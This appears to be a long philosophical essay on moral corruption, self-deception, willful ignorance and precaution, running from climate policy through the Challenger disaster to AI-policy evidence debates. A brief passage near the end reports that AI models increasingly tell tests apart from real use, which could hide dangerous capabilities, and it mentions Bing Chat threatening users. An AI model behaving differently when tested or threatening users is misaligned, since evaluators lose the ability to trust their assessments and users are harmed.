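Darrel Moellendorf, another philosopher, disputes the premise. Renewable energy has become cheaper than fossil fuels, so he thinks cutting emissions need no longer cost the living anything, and the temptation disappears. Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, responds with Brett Christophers's argument that investors look at profit rather than price, and that fossil fuels remain more profitable unless states intervene heavily. Cheap solar power probably weakens the temptation for people who buy energy, but much less for people who own oil fields.

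Di Paola doubts that everyone in charge has wrongdoing to hide. Gardiner's "we" may refer to individuals, companies or governments. Companies answer first to living shareholders and governments first to living citizens, so a short horizon may be morally justified for them. Gardiner replies that on this view a government could take modest benefits for two or three generations, impose severe harm on everyone after that, and escape criticism. He is right that this is hard to accept, because a government's right to put living citizens first doesn't entitle it to seriously harm later generations.

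Di Paola also objects to the comparison with John Dashwood because John had made a promise, while nobody alive has promised future generations anything. Gardiner answers that nearly every country committed itself to protecting present and future generations in the UN climate convention of 1992, though he thinks the duty would be almost as strong without that commitment. Countries made the commitment to one another, not to future generations, but John also made his promise to his father, not to his sisters, so the two cases are closer than Di Paola allows. Gardiner's reply works better for governments than for individuals, because individuals did not sign the convention.

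Gardiner also says that moral theories deal poorly with the distant future, which is hard to reconcile with his assumption that our duties are clear enough for people to distort. He replies that people can recognize a clear wrong without a complete theory. That is enough for extreme cases, such as ruining later people for a small gain. It helps less in deciding exactly how much the living should give up, because people may disagree about that without anyone being corrupt.

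Di Paola's best objection is that better reasoning may not be a remedy if the root of the problem is that people care too little about what is distant, because corruption works by changing their judgment of what is best. He recommends resolves, which are intentions that people adopt freely and keep even when their inclinations or new information weigh against them. Growing food in a city garden is one of his examples. Gardiner finds this too rigid, since a virtuous person should respond to reasons and evidence. A resolve that survives all contrary evidence does look like delusion, but Di Paola is right that clear thinking isn't enough to make people act. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, adds that moral ambivalence may hold back even people who care deeply about climate change.

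Fritsch thinks the diagnosis is incomplete without what he calls "economic corruption". States depend on private firms for taxes, investment and jobs, and firms can fund campaigns or threaten to move abroad. An official who sees through every bad argument may still give in to this pressure. Fritsch cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that fossil fuel subsidies came to $7 trillion in 2022, about 7 per cent of the world economy. Most of that sum, rather than being cash, is damage that fuel prices leave out, such as illness from air pollution. The estimate supports his case in one respect, because many of the people harmed are alive now, and buck-passing between generations cannot explain why governments fail to protect them.

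Gardiner accepts the term "economic corruption" as long as it covers more than capitalism, and points out that some of the most powerful fossil fuel producers are state-owned. Fritsch grants that buck-passing can tempt any economic system. They still disagree about emphasis, and Gardiner takes a risk by suggesting that explaining everything by capitalism could itself be a form of moral corruption. He expects some critics of capitalism to say the same about his own theory. Anyone can make this accusation against a rival, and it doesn't settle the disagreement. An argument that is convenient for the person making it should be checked more carefully, but it may still be correct.

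Shahar and Schmidtz (2026), in *We never had Paris: Climate accords and human progress*, raise the question of whether failed climate talks need a special diagnosis. They think diplomacy normally fails on hard problems. If so, critics could say that moral corruption adds little to the explanation. Gardiner isn't sure they mean to go that far. He replies that a normal failure can still have causes worth identifying, and that diplomacy as governments now practise it may be closer to a symptom than the main cause.

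That is a reasonable reply, but Gardiner still has to separate the failures his theory explains from ordinary ones, and he puts this off. The obvious comparison is the Montreal Protocol, the successful treaty on the ozone layer. Shahar and Schmidtz, who think diplomacy can work when countries' incentives line up, cite it with approval. But a thinner ozone layer also threatened living people with skin cancer, so Gardiner would have expected less temptation to pass the problem on to later generations. The treaty's success therefore fits both accounts.

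## How institutions deceive themselves and avoid knowing

Gardiner expects people to pass burdens on to others without admitting it, even to themselves. Philosophers have found it hard to explain how one person can deceive themselves in this way. It is even harder to explain how a ministry, a company or a space agency can do so, because it has no single mind. Institutions can also avoid learning bad news by not asking for it, which is a different fault from self-deception.

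### Two accounts of self-deception

The traditional account of self-deception models it on lying to another person, except that the liar and the victim are the same person. On this account, an official who deceives himself into thinking a dam is safe believes that it is unsafe and deliberately gets himself to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that follow. The static paradox is that he must hold both beliefs at once. The dynamic paradox is that he must trick himself without noticing, because a trick he knows about won't fool him.

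Defenders of this account divide the mind, either over time or into parts. The official might destroy the inspection reports, write reassuring entries in his diary and count on forgetting that he did so. A year later he reads the diary and sincerely believes it. The philosopher Donald Davidson instead proposed a boundary within the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he thought a person could hold two contradictory beliefs as long as the person never put them together. But most self-deception happens much faster than in the diary case, and critics object to inventing divisions in the mind just to explain it.

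Alfred Mele, another philosopher, needs neither a plan nor a hidden belief. In his account the official deceives himself if four things are true:

1. He comes to believe that the dam is safe, and it isn't.
2. He treats the evidence in a biased way because of what he wants.
3. That bias causes the belief.
4. The evidence he has supports the opposite conclusion better.

Mele later added that the official consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the dam is unsafe, and that he wrongly believes his reasoning is careful and critical. These conditions are meant to be enough for self-deception, but a case can count as self-deception without meeting all of them.

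Critics ask why people with strong wishes so often see the facts correctly anyway. Mele answers that people weigh how bad it would be for them to be wrong in each direction. If an official lives below a dam, wrongly believing it safe could kill him, so he wants good evidence. If he lives elsewhere and repairs would ruin his budget, a little reassurance is enough to convince him. Mele's answer doesn't predict every case, but it implies that when a danger falls mainly on later people, those deciding now need little evidence to believe that all is well, because they would suffer little if they were wrong.

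Some philosophers think Mele leaves out the most interesting people, who say all is well but act as if they know it isn't. Mele replies that suspecting something is wrong is enough to explain such behaviour. His account is also easier to apply to public life, since a critic can examine how officials treated the evidence without finding a secret plan.

### What it means for a group to deceive itself

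A group may deceive itself because many of its members do. If nine of the ten people on a dam board want to avoid repairs and each misreads the reports for that reason, the board's belief is the sum of theirs. Members can also help one another stay deceived. A member who finds a worrying report may seek out colleagues who will explain it away, which reassures them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the others have hidden all the evidence from a member, he is misinformed rather than self-deceived, because his own wishes did not produce the mistake.

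A board can also hold a belief that most of its members doubt. Suppose all ten members privately think that the dam is weak. The safety committee may forward only confirmed defects, and confirming one takes two years. The board therefore describes the dam as sound in its papers and budgets as if it were. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert would say that the members have jointly committed to the belief as a body, whatever each privately thinks.

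A slow procedure can produce a false belief by accident, so this is not yet self-deception. The board deceives itself, in anything like Mele's sense, only if it has the contrary evidence somewhere and handles it badly because of something the board wants. The two-year rule would be a good candidate for self-deception if the board accepted reports of good news without confirmation. The test for a shadow solution is similar, since it requires that the interests of people with power over a policy explain its narrow design.

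### How denial spreads

In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) asks when one person's refusal to face bad news makes others refuse too. In his model, everyone sees the same news, and nobody's effort makes anyone else's more productive. He deliberately leaves out two other possible explanations, that people follow a crowd because they think it knows something and that they keep quiet for fear of the boss.

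The members of a group share a project whose value per unit of effort, θ, is high after good news and low after bad. Each member chooses whether to put in effort, at a cost *c*. A member's eventual payoff is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others],

so 1 − α measures how far each depends on the rest. Members also enjoy or dread the future while they wait for it, and *s* is the weight they give to those feelings. If they do not discount the future and denial itself costs nothing, a member's total is

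−*c* × own effort + *s* × expected payoff + actual payoff.

When a member of an institution gets bad news, he can accept it and stop work, or put it out of mind and carry on with hope. The hope is real while it lasts, but a member who knows he tends to ignore bad news can't be completely confident in it.

In this invented example, two departments share a project worth 4 after good news and −4 after bad. Good news has a probability of 0.9, effort costs 1, each department depends equally on its own effort and the other's (α = 0.5), and *s* is 0.7. Bad news arrives, and a department that denies it still thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the project is good. Each cell gives the total for the department in that row.

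| | The other department faces the news | The other department denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the news | 0 | −3.4 |
| Denies the news | −0.62 | −2.76 |

A department does better with realism if the other department is realistic (a payoff of 0 rather than −0.62), and better with denial if the other is in denial (−2.76 rather than −3.4). The departments can therefore settle into either both being realistic or both being in denial, although both would be better off with realism.

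Feelings about the future make denial worthwhile for a department only when the other department is also in denial. In either case, denial takes away 3 units, 1 for the effort and 2 for the department's own contribution to the failure. If the other department is realistic, denial adds 2.38 units of pleasant anticipation, which isn't enough to make up for the loss. If the other department is in denial, it adds 2.24 units and also removes 1.4 units of dread, because a department that faces the news has to watch the other one wreck the project. The total gain is then 3.64 units, which is more than the loss. Other people's denial makes the truth worse, and so harder to face. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

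Denial spreads only if it harms others. If extra effort would help the others even after bad news, as in a struggling sports team, one member's optimism improves everyone's prospects and makes the truth easier for them to bear. The outcome also depends on *s*, the weight on feelings. With the numbers above, both departments face the news if *s* is below about 0.58, and both deny it if *s* is above 0.75. Between those values, either outcome can last.

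In the example, a sufficiently terrible danger ends denial. If the failed project were worth −8 instead of −4, a department beside a denier would do slightly better by facing the facts, at −6.8 against −7.04. But Bénabou shows that worse news can push a realistic group into denial when people's fates are very closely tied or good news seemed very likely at the start.

In organizations, denial tends to spread downwards, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's mistakes, while an overzealous worker does the manager little harm. A group may also refuse to listen to a dissenter even though it would have been wise to protect dissent in advance. Averaged over good and bad news, the habit of denial leaves each department in the example worse off by 0.78, partly because it can never fully trust its good news either. Yet once bad news has come, people who care enough about hope will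 all prefer not to hear it. Bénabou sees this as a reason to protect whistle-blowers and a free press before anyone needs them.

The evidence for the model is indirect. In experiments that Bénabou cites, people who received information about their IQ ranking adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news. He also cites a study of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. They were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy homes at the top of the market, which suggests they believed what they were selling. Neither finding shows that denial spread from one person to another for the reason he gives, and he says that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

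The model also fits some existential risks better than others. In the model, denial spreads because other people's mistakes will hurt the person deciding what to believe, as they might in a nuclear war or with an uncontrollable AI. With slow sea-level rise, officials have less dread to escape, and Mele's point about errors that do little harm to the person making them is the better explanation. Bénabou names global warming as a possible case, and the model can apply to people who expect to suffer from it or who love their grandchildren. Their concern for the victims may make denial more tempting, because it makes the truth more painful.

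### Choosing not to find out

Willful ignorance means avoiding information that one suspects would create a duty to act. The dam official is willfully ignorant if he cancels an inspection because he fears what it would reveal. He can do this without deceiving himself. The philosopher Richard Holton points out that someone might readily admit to ignoring certain data because they would upset a belief he cherishes. Such a person may be wrong about the world without being mistaken about himself. Bénabou treats this kind of avoidance in a separate version of his model, in which people dislike learning about risks early. The avoidance spreads in much the same way, when one person's ignorance adds to the risks others bear.

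Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the willfully ignorant are as much to blame as people who know. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in it and said he hadn't known it was there. A federal appeals court held that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable. The usual argument for this view is that ignorance shouldn't excuse people who stayed ignorant to avoid blame.

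The argument is weaker for people who would have behaved differently if they had known. The legal philosopher David Luban contrasts a fox, who avoids knowledge so that he can carry on safely, with an ostrich, who hides from it out of weakness and might have stopped had he known. Deborah Hellman adds that people sometimes have good reasons not to know, as when a defence lawyer doesn't ask whether a client is guilty. Alexander Sarch takes a middle position, that the ignorant person is as culpable as the knowing one only if his failure to find out was a serious enough breach of duty.

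Sarch's view seems right for officials. An official's job gives him a duty to know about a dam's condition that a tourist doesn't have, and the more people live below the dam, the worse it is for him to cancel an inspection. A similar principle applies to self-deception. As the philosopher Elizabeth Linehan argues, people should check the beliefs they act on in proportion to the harm those actions might do. Neil Levy doubts that self-deceivers are usually responsible, because they don't notice their bias and so can't control it. But an official can meet Linehan's duty without seeing his own bias, for example by having someone with no stake in the answer inspect the dam.

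### The moral wiggle room experiments

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang designed the best-known test of willful ignorance in 2007. Each participant chose between two ways to divide money with an anonymous stranger. The chooser always got $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but the stranger's payoffs had two equally likely versions.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $5 each |
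| Interests agree | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

Dana and his colleagues had people choose between two payouts for themselves and a stranger. In one group, people knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, and 14 of the 19 (74 per cent) gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get $5. People in the other group did not know whether their interests conflicted, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these 32 people, 14 (44 per cent) never clicked. Among the 16 whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, only 6 (38 per cent) chose the generous option. Dana and his colleagues called the uncertainty "moral wiggle room" because it let people take the extra dollar without knowing whether they had hurt anyone.

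Those groups were small, but Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined later work covering 6,531 participants, 33,603 decisions and 56 treatment effects. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. In *Reluctant altruism*, Vu and Molho describe a later experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, where the average gap was 20 points.

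How many people stay ignorant depends heavily on the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the 14 studies with available figures. It also reports that ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they would see the information unless they declined it.

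Researchers disagree about why people choose not to look at the information. Vu and colleagues favour the explanation that people want an excuse to be selfish, partly because participants who chose to look were more generous than those who got the information automatically. That would make sense if the people who wanted to be selfish had chosen not to look. But Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, think this conclusion is premature. A participant who isn't paying attention doesn't click to see the information either, and then naturally takes the $6.

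To separate the motives for avoiding information, researchers had the same people make several kinds of choice. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 per cent chose not to learn what the charity would get. When they divided money between two charities, with nothing to gain themselves, 20.4 per cent still didn't look. Even when one option was better for a charity and worse for nobody, 13.5 per cent didn't look. By the researchers' classification, people who avoided information only when their own money was at stake made about 41 per cent of the choices not to look in the first situation. The rest came mostly from people who seemed to dislike trade-offs or to be inattentive. So selfish excuse-making is real, but it probably explains less than half of the avoidance in these experiments.

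The same study bears on the dispute about blame. Among people who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake, 43 per cent were also selfish when they had full information, resembling Luban's fox. Another 52 per cent were generous when they knew the facts and selfish only when they could avoid them, which is more like the ostrich. If officials divide similarly, telling them the facts would change what many of them do.

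These experiments are far removed from decisions in a government ministry. The participants acted alone and anonymously, for a few dollars, and a click gave them free, brief and certainly true information. An official who wants to know whether a laboratory is safe may need two years and an expert panel, and the panel may disagree. Officials also have superiors, lawyers and voters who may punish them for not knowing. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, an experiment closer to public life, found no such effect when participants could take bribes. It suggests that people may have less need for an excuse where taking a bribe is not a serious breach of a norm.

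A public warning about a pandemic or a failing dam usually arrives whether or not anyone asked for it, so officials must decide what to do with it. Bénabou's version with denial fits that situation better than a choice not to press a button does.

The finding about defaults is the one most likely to apply to institutions, because institutions choose their own defaults. An agency that learns about a hazard only if someone proposes, funds and approves a study is like a participant who has to click to see the information. If a law required the study unless a minister refused it in writing, the agency would learn about the hazard by default. The experiments give some reason to expect that fewer ministers would refuse a study than would fail to request one, though none of the experiments tested ministers.

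### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but the morning was very cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring into place. NASA's records already contained evidence of the danger. The presidential commission on the accident found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

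The biologist Robert Trivers calls this organizational self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that NASA had strong incentives to present the risk as small, and that its safety unit mishandled the data. NASA's leaders did not hear from the parts of the organization where people knew better, much as an unwelcome thought stays out of a person's consciousness.

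*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concluded that NASA managers had followed their safety rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote it after years in the archives and many interviews, had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the launch schedule. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated, ran tests, calculated that the ring would still seal with much more damage, and recorded the problem as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights fell within the range they now expected. When the damage was worse, they tested again and widened the range. Each step was documented, passed the proper reviews, and made the next one look ordinary. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

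On a call the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast implied that the joints would be below freezing. NASA managers objected that gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F, so the link with cold was unclear. The engineers were very worried but didn't have the calculations that NASA's engineering culture required. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Nobody on the call had compared the temperatures of all the flights with and without seal damage, which would have made the engineers' case much stronger.

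Vaughan found strong evidence that NASA's managers didn't lie or knowingly gamble with seven lives. They weren't willfully ignorant that evening either, since they spent hours discussing the data. But Mele's account of self-deception doesn't require conscious wrongdoing, so Vaughan's findings don't settle whether NASA deceived itself. That depends on whether the organization treated evidence differently depending on whether it favored what NASA wanted.

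Before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show with numbers that the cold was dangerous, although nobody had numbers to show that a launch below freezing was safe. An organization that wanted only to know the truth would have treated the lack of data as a reason to wait. Vaughan can answer that this imbalance came from routine, because NASA had already accepted the O-rings as a reasonable risk and anyone who wanted to reopen the matter had to supply new proof. Yet she also describes how pressure to keep flying had become part of the ordinary culture in which people made such judgments. If that pressure explains why it was so much easier to accept the risk than to reopen it, NASA deceived itself, though perhaps no individual did. If the engineers would have come to accept the damage as normal even with no schedule to keep, it was an honest mistake. Vaughan's history makes some of each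 likely, but it can't show what NASA would have done without the pressure.

In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, after insulating foam had damaged its wing during the launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was still in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers did not pursue the requests. The investigators, whom Bénabou quotes, blamed a "strong cultural bias" and "optimistic organizational thinking". Managers who sincerely thought the foam harmless were not avoiding knowledge they feared. But NASA had less excuse than it had with *Challenger*, because the inquiry into that disaster had given it good reason to distrust its own sense of what was normal.

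## When scientific uncertainty justifies waiting

On the evening before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's managers were wrong to ask for proof that the cold was dangerous, which nobody had, but asking for proof isn't always a mistake. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 per cent. Nobody rushed to build a rocket to deflect it, but astronomers kept watching, and within about a week they had cut the estimate to roughly 1 in 25,000.

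People who call for delay because "the science is uncertain" may be claiming that nobody has proved the danger, that waiting will bring useful knowledge, or that acting now would be hard to reverse. All three were true of the asteroid, but often only some of them are true. The danger from a new chemical may be unproven because nobody is studying it, so we will learn nothing by waiting. Or the precaution may be a cheap filter that anyone could remove next year. Showing that a danger is unproven is usually easy, and people who want delay can show only that and let their listeners assume the other two claims.

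### What waiting is worth

The classic economic argument for waiting comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 10, and the intact valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. If the government had to decide today, it would compare 10 with the valley's average value of 8, and build. If a two-year study will reveal the valley's value, the government can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 16 and build the dam if it is worth 0, for an average of 13. The extra 3 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is better unless the benefits lost by going two years without the dam exceed 3.

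In this example, waiting means leaving the valley alone. With greenhouse gases or a risky technology, waiting usually means continuing an activity that may do permanent harm, so the same argument can favour restricting the activity now. It doesn't always, because spending can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions fishing fleets, since trawlers have few other uses. A country that scraps its coal plants can't easily get them back if the danger turns out to be small.

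A simple rule brings these considerations together. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p* and would then do harm *H*. Acting now costs *C* and prevents all the harm. The alternative is to wait until research shows whether the danger is real. If it isn't, waiting has cost nothing. If it is, a share *d* of the harm has already got through, and preventing the rest costs *K*. Waiting is better on average when

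*p*(*dH* + *K*) < *C*.

Let *C* be 10, *H* 1,000, *p* 0.05 and *K* 20. If a tenth of the harm occurs during the delay, waiting costs 0.05 × (100 + 20) = 6, which is less than 10, so the government should wait. If three tenths occurs, waiting costs 0.05 × (300 + 20) = 16, so the government should act now. The evidence for the danger is equally weak in both cases. In the second case, acting now would cost less than waiting even if there were a 96 per cent chance that the danger didn't exist.

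The rule assumes that research settles the question, that the government then acts on the answer, and that nobody can recover money spent on a false alarm. Each of the last three rows of this table changes one of those assumptions.

| Situation | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the harm gets through | 6 | 10 | Wait |
| Three tenths get through | 16 | 10 | Act |
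| A tenth gets through, research settles nothing, and the government acts after the delay anyway | 25 | 10 | Act |
| A tenth gets through, and there is a one-in-five chance that the government ignores proof of danger | 14.8 | 10 | Act |
| A tenth gets through, but the government can recover 6 of the 10 after a false alarm | 6 | 4.3 | Act |

The possibility that a government will ignore the proof matters most for rationalized inaction. Never acting would mean an average loss of 50, so with these numbers, waiting makes sense only if the government is at least 91 per cent likely to act once the proof arrives. A government that has already explained away several warnings can't claim to be that reliable.

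For a disaster that strikes all at once, *d* is better understood as the chance that it comes before the evidence does. If the disaster itself would be the first clear evidence, *d* is 1 and waiting can't help. The rule is also weak for the largest dangers, because when *H* is big enough, following it means acting against almost any danger, however improbable, and applying it requires a value for *p* that nobody may have.

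### Precautionary principles

At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention, also from 1992, has nearly the same wording, with "should" in place of "shall". It adds that climate policies should be cost-effective, so as to bring global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

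Under both texts, governments may not delay merely because a danger is not fully proven. They may still argue that a short study would improve the decision or that a measure costs too much, and neither text specifies how much evidence is enough. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) report in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* that critics find the current formulations of the principle too vague to guide decisions.

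Gardiner proposed a more exact "core" precautionary principle in 2006. It uses a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example with the faster harm, the worst outcome is a loss of 10 if people act now and 320 if they wait, so maximin favours acting, and nobody has to estimate *p*.

As a rule for everything, maximin would be absurd. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone in New York who followed it would turn down a wonderful job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and uses maximin only when they hold:

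1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.

He also requires the outcomes to be realistic possibilities. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for cases that cost–benefit analysis can't handle, finds that scholars on all sides agree on that requirement. Harsanyi's traveller case fails the first two conditions, because people know how rarely airliners crash and the traveller cares a great deal about the job.

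*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured our intuitions about the central cases. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that match those intuitions better and that nobody can rank by strength. The paper may well be right about precaution in general, but a principle for the worst dangers doesn't have to cover every precaution a navigator takes.

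The best-known objection is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument, in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Under this principle, a country worried about reactor accidents should give up nuclear power, but it may then burn more coal, which is also dangerous. Slow approval of new drugs protects some patients from side effects, but others die of diseases the drugs would have treated.

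Sunstein's objection defeats any principle that every conceivable harm can trigger. It is much weaker against Gardiner's principle, because the options often have very different worst outcomes. A loss of 320 may be unacceptable when a loss of 10 is not. Daniel Steel, another defender of precaution, also requires consistency, so that nobody may use a version of the principle to justify a measure that the same version would rule out. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle against catastrophes.

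His objection still holds when action and inaction could both realistically end in catastrophe. Solar geoengineering may be such a case. A pause in AI development would be another if it let a much less careful developer take the lead. Maximin offers little help in these cases, and people have to compare the probabilities as well as they can. Gardiner's second condition can also fail, because someone whose child has an untreatable disease may care very much about what faster research could bring.

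### Doubt as a tactic

On 21 December 2004, a US federal task force recommended that importing prescription drugs from Canada remain illegal, because it "could not be sure" that they would be safe. The next day, the US Forest Service decided that it couldn't be sure that logging would harm the environment, and dropped requirements for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. In *SCAMming environmental policy*, the sociologist William Freudenburg uses these decisions to show that the outcome often depends on how an agency treats what it doesn't know. Uncertainty counted against the drugs and in favour of the loggers, so it can't have been the reason for the difference, though the agencies may have had other good reasons.

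Industries can exploit scientific uncertainty to block regulation. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) point out in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* that scientists can refute a theory but never finally prove one, and that most of their findings are probabilistic. If an agency may not regulate until the science is unambiguous, opponents can defeat most regulations or delay them for decades without winning the scientific argument or controlling the regulator. Freudenburg and his colleagues concluded that this tactic was more widespread than people had recognized. Their study was exploratory and drew on controversies that others had already documented, so it can't show what proportion of demands for certainty are insincere.

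S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run the company's campaign to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. After breaking with the company, he wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". But "always" goes too far, because the astronomers who waited for better data on the asteroid were right to delay action.

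The best-quantified case is Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 projections of future temperatures, dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with outside academics, and took the other four from elsewhere.

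Supran and his colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, and counted it as accurate if any difference fell within the statistical uncertainty. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on how they compared and counted the projections. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched independent academic and government projections. They also calculated skill scores, which give a perfect forecast 100 per cent and a forecast of no warming zero. For temperature over time, the company's projections averaged 67 per cent, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

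The company's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to "make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still calling the main causes of climate change uncertain.

Exxon could honestly have expressed doubt about the exact amount of warming. Its models had an average uncertainty of 21 per cent either way, so a projection of 0.20°C per decade would mean a range of about 0.16–0.24°C, or 0.8–1.2°C over fifty years. That uncertainty did not support the idea that there might be no human-caused warming at all.

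In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2023), Supran called the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claims that it has been falsely accused. The study is strong evidence that the company's public statements contradicted its own science, but weaker evidence about what individuals believed. Scientists in 1982 couldn't know how accurate their projections would prove, five of the twelve documents were published papers rather than secret memos, and an old memo doesn't show what Tillerson thought thirty years later. Supran and Oreskes also disclose that they have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies. Raymond and Tillerson may have lied or persuaded themselves that what they said was true, but either way the public got a much less accurate picture of the evidence than the company had.

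### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Experts disagree about whether the gravest dangers from AI are real, and no company has accurate internal projections of them. Calling for more evidence is therefore easier to defend than it was for climate change in 2000. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

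In the terms of the earlier rule, rapid progress raises *d*, the share of the harm that gets through during a delay, and the danger of entrenching bad measures raises *C*. Researchers may also learn less by waiting than they used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Findings also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the same report said that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

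In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The political dispute is about when governments should require such steps.

The debate began over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. In September 2024, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later, arguing in part that regulation must be based on empirical evidence.

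Bommasani and colleagues make a serious case that a major law based on a poor understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They point out that US and European rules at the time applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that no solid evidence supported those thresholds. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. If an attacker could find the same instructions online, restricting a model would be expensive and prevent little harm.

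In the meantime, they recommend more transparency, testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and a blueprint that sets out in advance which policies should follow if particular capabilities or harms appear. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree on such a plan. It would also reduce the risk that a government ignores proof when it arrives, since officials would have to break a public commitment to do so.

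In 2025 Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because companies control so much of it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of how they arose. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, since opponents could use the documents in court. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster has no record to study. Nobody would survive human extinction to collect data on it, so requiring past data would rule out every precaution against it.

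Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is also a reason to quickly require developers to report what they know. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistle-blowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

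Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these rules would burden companies by noting that large developers had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. Others fear that reporting rules would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

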